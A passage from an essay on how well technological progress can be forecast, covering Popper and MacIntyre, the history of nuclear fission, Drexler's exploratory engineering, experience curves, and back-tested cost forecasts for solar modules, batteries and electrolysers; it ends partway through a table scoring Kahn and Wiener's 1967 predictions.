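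Popper was warier of trends. As Farnam Street explains, he thought that history happens only once, so nobody can derive from it the kind of law that physicists test by repeating an experiment. A trend may last for centuries and then change within a decade. Someone who extends a performance trend is assuming that the conditions behind it will continue. That assumption may still be reasonable, and Popper's proof does not rule it out.

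### MacIntyre's wheel

The Scottish philosopher MacIntyre gave the argument a more memorable form in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, says that any attempt to predict the wheel would have been "to invent the wheel".

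The argument concerns what MacIntyre called radical conceptual innovation, meaning an invention that consists mainly of a new idea. It works better for some inventions than for others, and the wheel is a weaker example than it seems. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the wheel to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building sailing boats. It was easy to picture a cylinder rolling on its edge but hard to attach one to a platform that stays still. The anthropologist David Anthony says that making a wheel and axle was difficult even once somebody had the idea. MacIntyre's forecaster would therefore have invented the concept of the wheel without working out how to build a usable one.

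The forecaster could also have left out the design and predicted only a function, that people would one day move heavy loads over land with much less effort. Anyone who dragged a sledge could have predicted this without inventing anything. But the forecast would have been vague, since canals, better roads and stronger oxen would all have made it come true.

MacIntyre's story does explain why a collection limited to explicit predictions will leave out some of the best predictions of wholly new technologies. A forecaster who describes a new machine in enough detail becomes one of its inventors. Historians remember Cayley and Tsiolkovsky as pioneers of aviation and spaceflight, although both also made excellent forecasts.

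MacIntyre described four sources of unpredictability, and new ideas were only one of them. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, lists the others as people's own undecided choices, contests in which each side has incomplete knowledge of the other, and pure chance. These three affect old and new technologies alike. For example, a government can cancel a larger airliner as easily as the first spaceship. MacIntyre also thought that much of life remains predictable, including what people schedule, what follows from natural causes, and statistical regularities. A steady fall in a product's price would be a statistical regularity, even if nobody could explain it.

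Some critics thought that MacIntyre's argument proved too much. His 1972 paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences*, had concluded that attempts to explain things scientifically in the social sciences were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that if he was right there could be no social science at all. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* makes a similar complaint about a later follower of Popper, who had called such prediction impossible. People predict one another's behaviour all the time, and economists do it whenever they rely on supply and demand.

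The same objection applies to technology. In 1960 people could sensibly predict a 400-seat airliner, although nobody had designed the engines that would lift the Boeing 747 in 1969 and, by Popper's reasoning, nobody could have known the finished design in advance. They didn't need to know the shape of the fan blades to make that prediction. If ignorance of a future design made forecasting impossible, it would rule out forecasts of extensions to existing technologies as well as forecasts of wholly new ones. To find a difference between the two, we have to ask what a forecaster needs to know in each case and whether anyone knows it yet.

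### Nuclear energy, date by date

Clarke listed nuclear energy as unexpected, but how unexpected it was depends on the year. By 1903 physicists had found that radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice in less than an hour, and keeps doing so for years. Atoms evidently held a huge store of energy, so a forecaster could reasonably predict that people would try to release it faster. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and a scientist who works out how to release the energy in 1933. Wells knew the energy existed but had no idea what would release it.

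In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He based this on experiments in his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released about seventy times the proton's energy. But the positive charge of the nucleus repels protons, so only about one proton in a billion caused a split, and the experimenters put in more than ten million times as much energy as they got out.

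Rutherford was right that nobody could expect to gain energy from proton beams, and according to *The Times*, he qualified his remark with the words "in this way". His mistake was to then dismiss everyone who hoped for atomic power. To justify that, he needed to know that no better process existed, and he had no evidence about processes that nobody had tried.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London and began to look for a better process. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard saw that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. One split would cause two, two would cause four, and after about eighty doublings the number of splits would match the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In his 1934 patent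 application, he also explained that the material had to exceed a certain size, because too many neutrons escape from a small piece.

In 1934, a forecaster could make the precise prediction that if such an element existed, people could use it to make power and explosives, but nobody knew whether one did. Szilard suspected beryllium and later tested indium, and neither worked. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which by then held the patent, that there was no longer any point in keeping it.

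The evidence Szilard needed had been available for four years. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that the nucleus might instead have broken into several large pieces, but hardly anyone took the suggestion seriously. In the same month that Szilard gave up on his patent, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that bombarded uranium contained barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about twenty million times as much energy as an exploding molecule of TNT.

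Within weeks, this discovery, called fission, changed what people could predict. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission releases two or more neutrons on average, so uranium met Szilard's condition. A chain reaction was now a reasonable forecast, but a usable bomb was not yet, because Niels Bohr had argued that most of the fission took place in uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though they thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

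In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that if someone separated out the uranium-235, a chain reaction would start in a sphere of about 600 grams. They estimated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

The true critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 52 kilograms. Nobody had a pure sample to measure, and Frisch and Peierls assumed that neutrons split its nuclei much more readily than they do. This made the radius of their sphere about four times too small. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so their estimate of the mass was dozens of times too low. The method they recommended for separating the uranium also didn't work. But they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and an aircraft dropped one in August 1945.

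The 1940 forecast concerned a wholly new technology, and it was badly wrong about the mass and the manufacturing method. It was still a far better guide than anything written before December 1938, because engineers could work on the problems that remained. Before then, forecasters did not know that uranium could undergo fission, and engineering skill could not make up for that.

### Comte and the stars

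Auguste Comte made a more sweeping claim than Rutherford when he denied that anyone would ever learn what the stars are made of. He accepted that astronomers could work out the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and movements. But he reasoned that a chemist needed a sample, and people could only look at the stars.

This was an accurate description of chemistry in 1835. But Comte didn't know that each element, when hot enough, emits and absorbs light of particular wavelengths, so a star's light can show which elements it contains. The German optician Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1814, but nobody could explain them. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen matched such lines to elements they had heated in the laboratory, and Kirchhoff soon identified sodium and iron in the Sun. Astronomers did the same for other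 stars in the 1860s.

Popper's argument applies to Comte as much as to anyone who predicts new inventions. Saying that nobody will ever learn something is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge, and it requires knowing that no future method will work. A physicist has much better grounds for ruling out perpetual motion, because the conservation of energy applies to every machine, including ones nobody has thought of. Comte had no such law and knew only that the existing methods failed. Rutherford had no law of nature against atomic power either, since his own experiments had shown that the energy was there.

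### Exploratory engineering

If known laws can show that some machines are impossible, they might also show that others are possible long before anyone can build them. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering and developed it most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992). He designs a machine that nobody has the tools to make, then uses established physics to check whether it would work. Tsiolkovsky had done something similar for rockets.

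An ordinary engineer has to design something that a factory can make now and that customers will prefer to its rivals. An exploratory engineer can ignore both requirements and choose a bulky, inefficient design with large safety margins because it is easy to analyse. If that design would work, people with better tools will be able to do at least as well, so the analysis gives a lower bound on what future machines can do. It can't give an upper bound, because future engineers may also use effects that nobody has discovered. It also can't tell us when such machines will be built, since it doesn't show how long the tools will take to develop or whether anyone will pay for them.

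Drexler's best-known proposals are for machines that build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. One part he analysed was a robot arm about 100 nanometres long, roughly a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, made of about four million atoms. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, and if the tip of the arm shakes too much, it will put molecules in the wrong place.

Physicists can calculate the shaking with a standard formula:

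typical error² = *kT* ÷ stiffness

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The stiffness is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. Drexler estimated it at about 25 newtons per metre from the known strength of diamond-like materials. Dividing *kT* by the stiffness and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.013 nanometres.

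Two bonded carbon atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart. To be off by half that distance in a given direction, the tip would have to stray six times as far as it typically does, which happens about twice in a billion tries. The margin depends heavily on the stiffness. At 10 newtons per metre, the tip would be that far off about once in 6,500 tries, far too often for a machine that has to place millions of atoms. An exploratory designer can make the arm thicker, and therefore stiffer, without worrying that it will be slower.

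The calculation shows that such an arm would hold steady enough if someone built it, but not that it could do useful chemistry. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it could not. He made two objections in a 2001 magazine article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He said that a machine would have to guide many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that a space about a nanometre across has no room for that many "fingers". He also said that the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so the atom being moved would often stick to them and not come off.

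Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, the arm holds a reactive molecule by an ordinary chemical bond and presses it against the right spot, where it forms a stronger bond with the workpiece. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules in living cells without any fingers. In an exchange with Drexler published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He also asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind for a machine that works in a vacuum. He argued that pressing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way an engineer wants.

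Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not designed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used only mechanical force from the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. This showed that one step of the kind Drexler needed was possible, but his machines would need a set of reliable steps, each with its own tool.

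The physicist Richard Jones raised further practical questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005). He asked whether the surfaces of very small diamond-like parts would keep their intended shape, since exposed atoms tend to rearrange themselves. He also asked what sequence of steps could lead from existing tools to the first machine. A year later, a National Research Council committee reviewed the field and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency that such manufacturing would eventually reach. Nobody had built the arm by thirty years after *Nanosystems* appeared.

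The delay doesn't refute Drexler's calculation, which had no date attached. But it shows that such a calculation offers little to someone deciding what to fund. Marshall and Meckling made a similar complaint about the phrase "technically feasible". Drexler's safety margins also protect only against errors in quantities the designer has thought of, such as stiffness, and not against a process the designer has left out, which only an experiment is likely to reveal. Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation ran less risk of such an omission, because people had been firing rockets for centuries and he was mainly calculating how far the same process could go.

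### Undiscovered facts and unfinished engineering

Some wholly new machines need only engineering before they can be built. Cayley's aeroplane needed a light engine, and Tsiolkovsky's rocket needed better pumps, better materials and a lot of money, but neither depended on an undiscovered law of nature. The X-ray machine, however, depended on a fact that nobody suspected. Nuclear power was an intermediate case between 1934 and 1938, when Szilard knew exactly which fact he needed but not whether it was true. A forecaster can often tell these cases apart in advance by trying to list what is still missing.

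Extensions of existing technologies can depend on undiscovered facts too. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In the six decades after their discovery in 1911, physicists raised the highest temperature at which any of them worked to about 23 degrees above absolute zero. Then in 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that appeared to superconduct at about 35 degrees, and within a year other researchers had passed 90 degrees. A superconducting wire that works at a higher temperature clearly extends an existing technology, but neither the past trend nor the accepted theory gave anyone grounds to predict that jump.

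Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore support only part of the usual assumption. Nobody can fully describe a machine that depends on a fact nobody has discovered or guessed. Wholly new technologies probably depend on such facts more often than extensions of existing ones do, because a new working principle often comes from a newly observed effect. Only a count of actual inventions could show how much more often. When the physics is already known, it is possible in principle to predict that a machine can be built, even if it is wholly new. It is harder to predict how well it will perform and when it will arrive, and extensions have a clear advantage there because engineers have already been measuring their predecessors.

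## How well do past trends predict the progress of an existing technology?

Once a technology is on sale, people usually record its cost or performance. These records form a performance trend, and the simplest forecast extends that trend. Researchers can test this method thousands of times by forecasting the later part of old records from the earlier part alone, then comparing the forecasts with what happened.

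### Two ways to extend a trend

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the figure to every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any cost that changes by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here e is about 2.718 and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If a device costs $100 today and μ is −0.10, it will cost about $90 in a year and $37 in ten years.

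The second regularity comes from aircraft factories. Theodore Wright, an American engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost of a unit = a × X^b

The Xth unit costs aX^b, where a is the cost of the first unit and b is negative. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^b, called the learning rate. If the first unit costs $100 and b is −0.322, the learning rate is 20 per cent. The second unit then costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11. After that, the maker has to build another thousand units to reduce the cost by a further 20 per cent.

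The two formulas often give nearly the same forecast. If total production grows at a steady yearly rate r, costs also fall at a steady yearly rate, equal to b × r. For solar panels, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found a b of −0.380 and an r of 0.318. Multiplying them gives −0.121 a year, the same rate the paper measured directly from prices.

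One study compared forecasts from the experience curve with forecasts from a plain yearly trend, using old records of 51 products, from transistors to beer. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though it was given the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, and could get that wrong.

Learning rates also vary widely around the familiar figure of 20 per cent. The same fits give rates of 44 per cent per doubling for transistors and 5 per cent for Danish wind turbines. The rate for isopropyl alcohol is 69 per cent, but it is based on nine years of data, during which total production grew by only about a quarter of a doubling.

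The experience curve is more useful to someone who can change production, such as a government that wants to know whether buying more batteries now will make them cheaper. The yearly trend can't be used to predict that, and the experience curve can only if production causes the savings. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Falling prices also attract buyers, so they may be partly causing the higher production.

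### Forecasting the past

Prices of similar products can move in opposite directions. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compared coal, nuclear power and solar modules. After inflation, coal cost about the same when the paper was written as it had in 1890. Nuclear electricity and solar modules both came into use in the late 1950s. Since then, American nuclear electricity had doubled or tripled in price, while the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. A sceptic could reasonably ask why any of these trends should continue.

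To find out, they collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Most were industrial chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy technologies, household goods, food and DNA sequencing.

They treated each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10 per cent this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost, with no tendency to return to the earlier trend. This method gave better forecasts, particularly over short horizons, than drawing a straight line through the data and treating each year's departure from it as temporary.

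The test went as follows.

1. Take six consecutive years of one technology's costs, which contain five yearly changes.
2. Average the five changes to estimate the drift.
3. Starting from the last of the six years, extend the cost at that rate for up to 20 years.
4. Compare each forecast with the recorded cost, then move the window forward a year and start again.

This produced 6,391 forecasts. A 10 per cent miss is large for milk but trivial for computer memory, so Farmer and Lafond could not simply average the errors. They divided each error by the technology's volatility (the typical size of its yearly shocks) and by the amount that errors should grow over the forecast horizon. If their model was right, the scaled errors for all 53 technologies should follow a single bell-shaped distribution. They followed it closely once the model allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the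 next.

Individual forecasts were often wrong, but the test showed how large their errors were likely to be. A forecaster who uses this method on an improving technology can therefore include a realistic range.

### Why a short record makes forecasts worse

The simple version of the model gives an exact formula for the forecast error, which has two sources. Let K be the volatility, m the number of past yearly changes on record, and t the horizon in years.

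First, a new shock arrives each year, with a variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) of K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²t after t years.

Second, the forecaster's estimate of the drift is slightly wrong. The estimate is an average of m independent changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies the same estimate every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large, or K²t²/m.

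Past and future shocks don't overlap, so the two variances can be added:

variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

Only the second part depends on the length of the record, and it grows faster than the first as the horizon lengthens. The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a K of 0.15 for solar modules. With five past changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.15 × √30 = 0.82. The model works in logarithms, so this corresponds to a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3. Roughly two times in three, the true cost will lie between the forecast divided by 2.3 and the forecast multiplied by 2.3. With 40 past changes, the bracket is 12.5 and the factor is 1.7. With an endless record, the factor would still be 1.6.

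A short record also makes it hard to estimate K itself. If a forecaster estimates K as 0.15 from five changes, a range that should contain the true cost 95 per cent of the time has to stretch almost tenfold in each direction, compared with about threefold if the same estimate comes from 40 changes.

The simple formula turned out to be too optimistic, since the mean squared errors in the test were about twice what it predicts. Shocks tend to carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction θ of last year's shock to this year's, and the formula becomes:

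variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

If θ is 0, this reduces to the simple formula. A θ of 0.63 best matched the errors. The table gives the factor for one standard deviation, again with K at 0.15.

| Horizon | 5 past changes, simple | 40 past changes, simple | 5 past changes, corrected | 40 past changes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
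| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.1 |

In the simple model, someone with 40 changes on record can forecast 20 years ahead as accurately as someone with five can forecast ten years ahead.

The correction has a weaker basis than the rest. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, then used the same errors to check the model. This check is partly circular, although one number had to fit twenty horizons at once. The average carry-over they measured in individual technologies was only about 0.25, which fitted much worse. Lafond and colleagues later found that the best value changed with the length of the record and the horizon, and took this as a sign that the model is not quite right.

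The main effect of a longer record doesn't depend on that number. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with up to 16 past changes, and the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts. If trends kept changing in ways that made old data misleading, longer records would have stopped helping.

This is good evidence that forecasts improve as a technology accumulates a record, but a technology can have a short record without relying on a new principle. An improved paint has no more years of data at its launch than the first laser had. Nuclear power and solar modules were about equally new in 1960, yet nuclear power became more expensive and solar modules became far cheaper.

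Existing technologies also differ greatly in how predictable they are, and those that improve fastest are the hardest to predict. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves at a rate of 0.05 a year would have a K of about 0.06, and one that improves at 0.50, as transistors did, would have a K of about 0.40. With five past changes and a ten-year horizon, the simple formula gives error factors of 1.4 and 9, respectively.

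### Early and late in a field's life

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compare young and established technologies more directly in *Beyond S-curves*. They forecast the number of papers that researchers upload each month to arXiv, an online archive, in 148 fields such as machine learning and mathematical physics. For each field, they forecast three years ahead from the first third of its record, which they called emerging, and from the first two-thirds, which they called established.

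They tried three methods. The first fits an S-curve, which assumes that growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The second, ARIMA, is a standard statistical method that projects a series from its recent values and forecast errors. The third is a neural network trained on the histories of some fields and then used to forecast others. The table shows the percentage errors for the fields left out of training.

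| Method | Emerging, median | Emerging, mean | Established, median | Established, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 42.9 | 5,876 | 22.9 | 35.2 |
| ARIMA | 51.5 | 60.2 | 26.7 | 49.7 |
| Neural network | 31.6 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 39.0 |

Every method did worse on the emerging stretches. The S-curve's very large mean error comes from a few extremely bad forecasts. When a field had not yet taken off, the fitting procedure could match the flat data well and still predict explosive growth just after the last point. An S-curve fits a finished history well, but the early data aren't enough to determine when steep growth will begin, or whether it will happen at all.

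The neural network lost the least accuracy on emerging fields, with a median error only 6.7 percentage points higher than on established ones. It was trained on how other fields developed, so its forecasts did not depend entirely on an emerging field's short record. Forecasters can therefore make up for part of that short record by using data from older fields, provided that the emerging field resembles them.

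But the comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage. Young fields publish fewer papers, and a miss of five papers is 50 per cent of ten but only 5 per cent of a hundred. Measured in papers, the mean errors of ARIMA and the neural network were about half as large on the emerging stretches. Paper counts also measure how active researchers are, not how well any machine works, and several of the fields are branches of pure mathematics. The formula from Farmer and Lafond is stronger evidence about machines.

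### Solar power

Most forecasters did badly at predicting solar prices after 2010, even though solar modules already had a record of more than thirty years. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), forecasters expected prices to fall by 2.6 per cent a year on average over the following decade, and none expected a fall of as much as 6 per cent a year. Prices actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average forecast implies a price almost four times too high.

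In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Ryan Wiser recalls that his team had expected large American solar plants to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2022 they cost $1,000.

In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues compared cost projections from 40 studies with actual prices and found the projections too high for solar power, wind power and batteries. According to pv magazine, prices had already fallen to the level that about half the projections gave for 2050, and some projections for large solar plants in 2050 were 30 per cent above the price at the time.

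The past trend predicted module prices better than the experts did. Prices had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and extending that trend from 2010 would have put the 2020 price at about 35 per cent of the 2010 price. The experts' average forecast implied 77 per cent, and the actual figure was about 20 per cent. An existing technology is easier to predict only if forecasters use its record, and many of these forecasters didn't trust it.

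Much of the error came from underestimating how many panels people would buy. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) explains that learning rates for solar modules and batteries have stayed fairly stable, but forecasters often assume too few doublings of production. If the price falls 23 per cent with each doubling, someone who expects three doublings and gets six will forecast more than twice the actual price.

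Extending the sales trend doesn't solve this. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production tends to stray from such trends more than cost does, and solar production has since done so. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy. But the International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario, which they quoted for comparison, now looks too cautious. It had solar panels supplying only 16 per cent of electricity in 2050.

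Their own forecast of module prices started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and used 33 past changes, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and a θ of 0.63. These figures give a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more than in 2013. For 2024 they give a central forecast of 27 cents and a 95 per cent range from 6 cents to $1.28.

Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt in 2024, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 money. That price was within the forecast range, although the forecast gave only about one chance in twenty of a price that low. But the top of the range was more than twenty times the bottom, so the forecast would have been of limited help to someone deciding whether to build a module factory.

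A second forecast was optimistic for its time but still slightly too cautious. In 2016 the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) predicted that the cost of solar electricity could fall by about 60 per cent by 2025, to five or six cents per kilowatt-hour. RenewEconomy called this stunning, because the research company Bloomberg New Energy Finance had just predicted the same fall by 2040. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* gives the actual figure for 2025 as 4.4 cents.

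The cost of solar electricity did not fall between 2024 and 2025. Equipment became cheaper, but borrowing became more expensive and new plants produced slightly less electricity for their size. Module prices can keep falling while the cost of electricity does not, because that cost also depends on interest rates, sunshine and builders' wages. These factors differ so much between countries that, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Farmer and Baumgärtner, 2025), solar and wind costs vary about tenfold.

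British economic modelling now uses their forecasts for 2050. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) quotes them as $3 to $15 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity and $43 for wind, with wind slowly approaching a floor of about $35. IRENA already puts onshore wind at $33 for 2025. The two figures may cover different projects or assume different interest rates, but some wind farms are already below the floor, so it is a doubtful basis for a forecast.

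### Batteries

Battery prices show how a good trend can fail in a single year. In December 2025, BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reported a record low, down from $1,474 in 2010. BloombergNEF expected the price to fall again in 2026, to $105 according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Colin McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of clean transport, listed falling battery prices among the trends the car industry could count on every year.

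The price rose instead. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports an average of $117 for 2026, only the second yearly rise since 2010. Demand for batteries to store electricity for power grids and data centres had soared, and American tariffs had raised prices in North America by 16 per cent. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 in the new survey's dollars, so the real rise was about 5 per cent and the forecast was about 8 per cent too low.

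A forecaster who had only the trend would have done worse than BloombergNEF's analysts. Prices fell by about 16 per cent a year from 2010 to 2025, and extending that trend gives $91 for 2026, which is about 20 per cent too low. The analysts also knew about the metal prices and the competition between Chinese factories, which helped them forecast one year ahead.

The miss is not evidence that the long trend has ended. If battery prices are about as volatile as solar module prices, the random-walk model predicts a miss this large, in either direction, about one year in seven. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that tariffs and shortages rarely change the course of prices over five or ten years. She still expects battery prices to fall, though more gradually than before.

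### A technology with hardly any record

Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, are at a much earlier stage of mass production. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) used them to show why experience curves are hard to apply to emerging technologies. The few measured learning rates are uncertain. Forecasters also have to decide whose experience to count, because several types of electrolyser compete and trade barriers may stop factories in one region from learning from those in another.

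The choice of which production to count makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose the world has built eight gigawatts of electrolysers, including one of a new type, and then builds another gigawatt of that type. If only the new type's own production counts, it has doubled, and at a learning rate of 20 per cent the cost falls by 20 per cent. If production of all types counts, it has grown by only an eighth, and the new type's cost falls by about 4 per cent. Both assumptions are reasonable, and Atouife and Jenkins found that such choices led to widely different cost forecasts.

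Solar forecasters had the same choice in principle, but they could use decades of price data to see which learning rate fitted the industry as a whole. Forecasters of a young technology don't yet have the data to tell which rate fits.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless applied the back-tested methods to electrolysers as well as to solar power, wind power and batteries. The methods can account for a short record by giving a wider range. But they assume that electrolysers will behave like the technologies used in the back-tests, which the back-tests can't confirm.

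### Which technologies have a trend at all

Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies mainly because data were available. Long price records seldom exist for products that failed early, so the collection consists almost entirely of technologies that survived. Much of the chemical data comes from a single 1972 book by a consulting firm that was promoting the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same collection, warn that it probably has a strong sample bias.

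Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, petrol and refined sugar, which adds a second selection effect. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, including years that were still in the future for many of the forecasts they were testing. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. For several decades, American experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, whereas their forecasts of solar costs were too high. The published error ranges therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and a forecaster needs to allow separately for the chance that a given technology will not.

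A trend can also be extended without knowing what design will continue it. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had about 5,000 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives about seven million in 1995, when Intel's newest processor had 5.5 million. Someone who made this forecast in 1974 would have been close without knowing how anyone would manufacture such a chip or what people would use it for. Such a forecast is useful for estimating future performance, and it avoids Popper's objection that nobody can know a future discovery in advance, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build.

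Because the trend is measured without regard to design, it can also span a change of working principle. The most volatile series in the collection is the cost of sequencing DNA, which dropped abruptly when laboratories switched to a new method around 2008. By the strict definition, the machines before and after the switch were different technologies. Some of the apparent predictability of an existing machine is therefore the predictability of progress in a job that several kinds of machine have done in turn.

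A machine that does a wholly new job has no past trend to extend. As m, the number of past changes, shrinks towards zero, t²/m grows without limit, and at zero the formula gives no forecast. Forecasters can only borrow rates of improvement from other technologies. Of the 53 rates that Farmer and Lafond list, the middle half lie between about 4 and 10 per cent a year, so a forecaster who knows nothing else might guess that a new product's cost will fall to between 37 and 67 per cent of its starting level in ten years. But half of the rates lie outside that range, all 53 technologies are successes, and the forecaster still needs a starting price.

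Fusion power has no price history because no commercial plant exists. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the experience curve to parts that factories could make repeatedly, such as magnets, lasers and standard buildings, and treats the learning rate as one more source of uncertainty. Some of these parts resemble products with production records, so the learning rate borrowed from those products isn't arbitrary. But engineers have to estimate the cost of the first unit, and every later cost is calculated from that estimate.

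## Have long-range forecasts been more accurate for some technologies than for others?

Most long-range forecasters predict that a machine will exist, or that people will be using it, by a certain year, rather than extending a cost curve. Several researchers have scored the accuracy of old collections of such predictions. Those who compared fields of technology found that forecasts about computing were unusually accurate.

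### Computing and everything else

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright recruited eight judges with experience in industry and universities to assess the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo"), for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5 ("What?"), for one that seemed absurd. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did.

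Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication passed. In every other field, including aerospace and transport, no more than 50 per cent did. Forecasts about computers and communication were thus more accurate than those about aerospace, even though by 1967 people had been flying aeroplanes for more than sixty years and buying computers for only about sixteen.

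The table shows the four forecasts the judges rated highest and the four they rated lowest, along with what already existed for each when Kahn and Wiener wrote.

| Forecast for 2000 | Rating | What existed in 1967 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide | Best four | Telephone cables, early communications satellites | Extension |
| Computers throughout business | Best four | Business computers | Extension |
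| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Best four | Satellites that relayed television to ground stations | Extension |
| Many uses for lasers | Best four | Working lasers | Extension |
| Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power | Worst four | A test that dug a large crater | Extension |
| Cheap ground-based missile defence | Worst four | Test interceptions | Extension |
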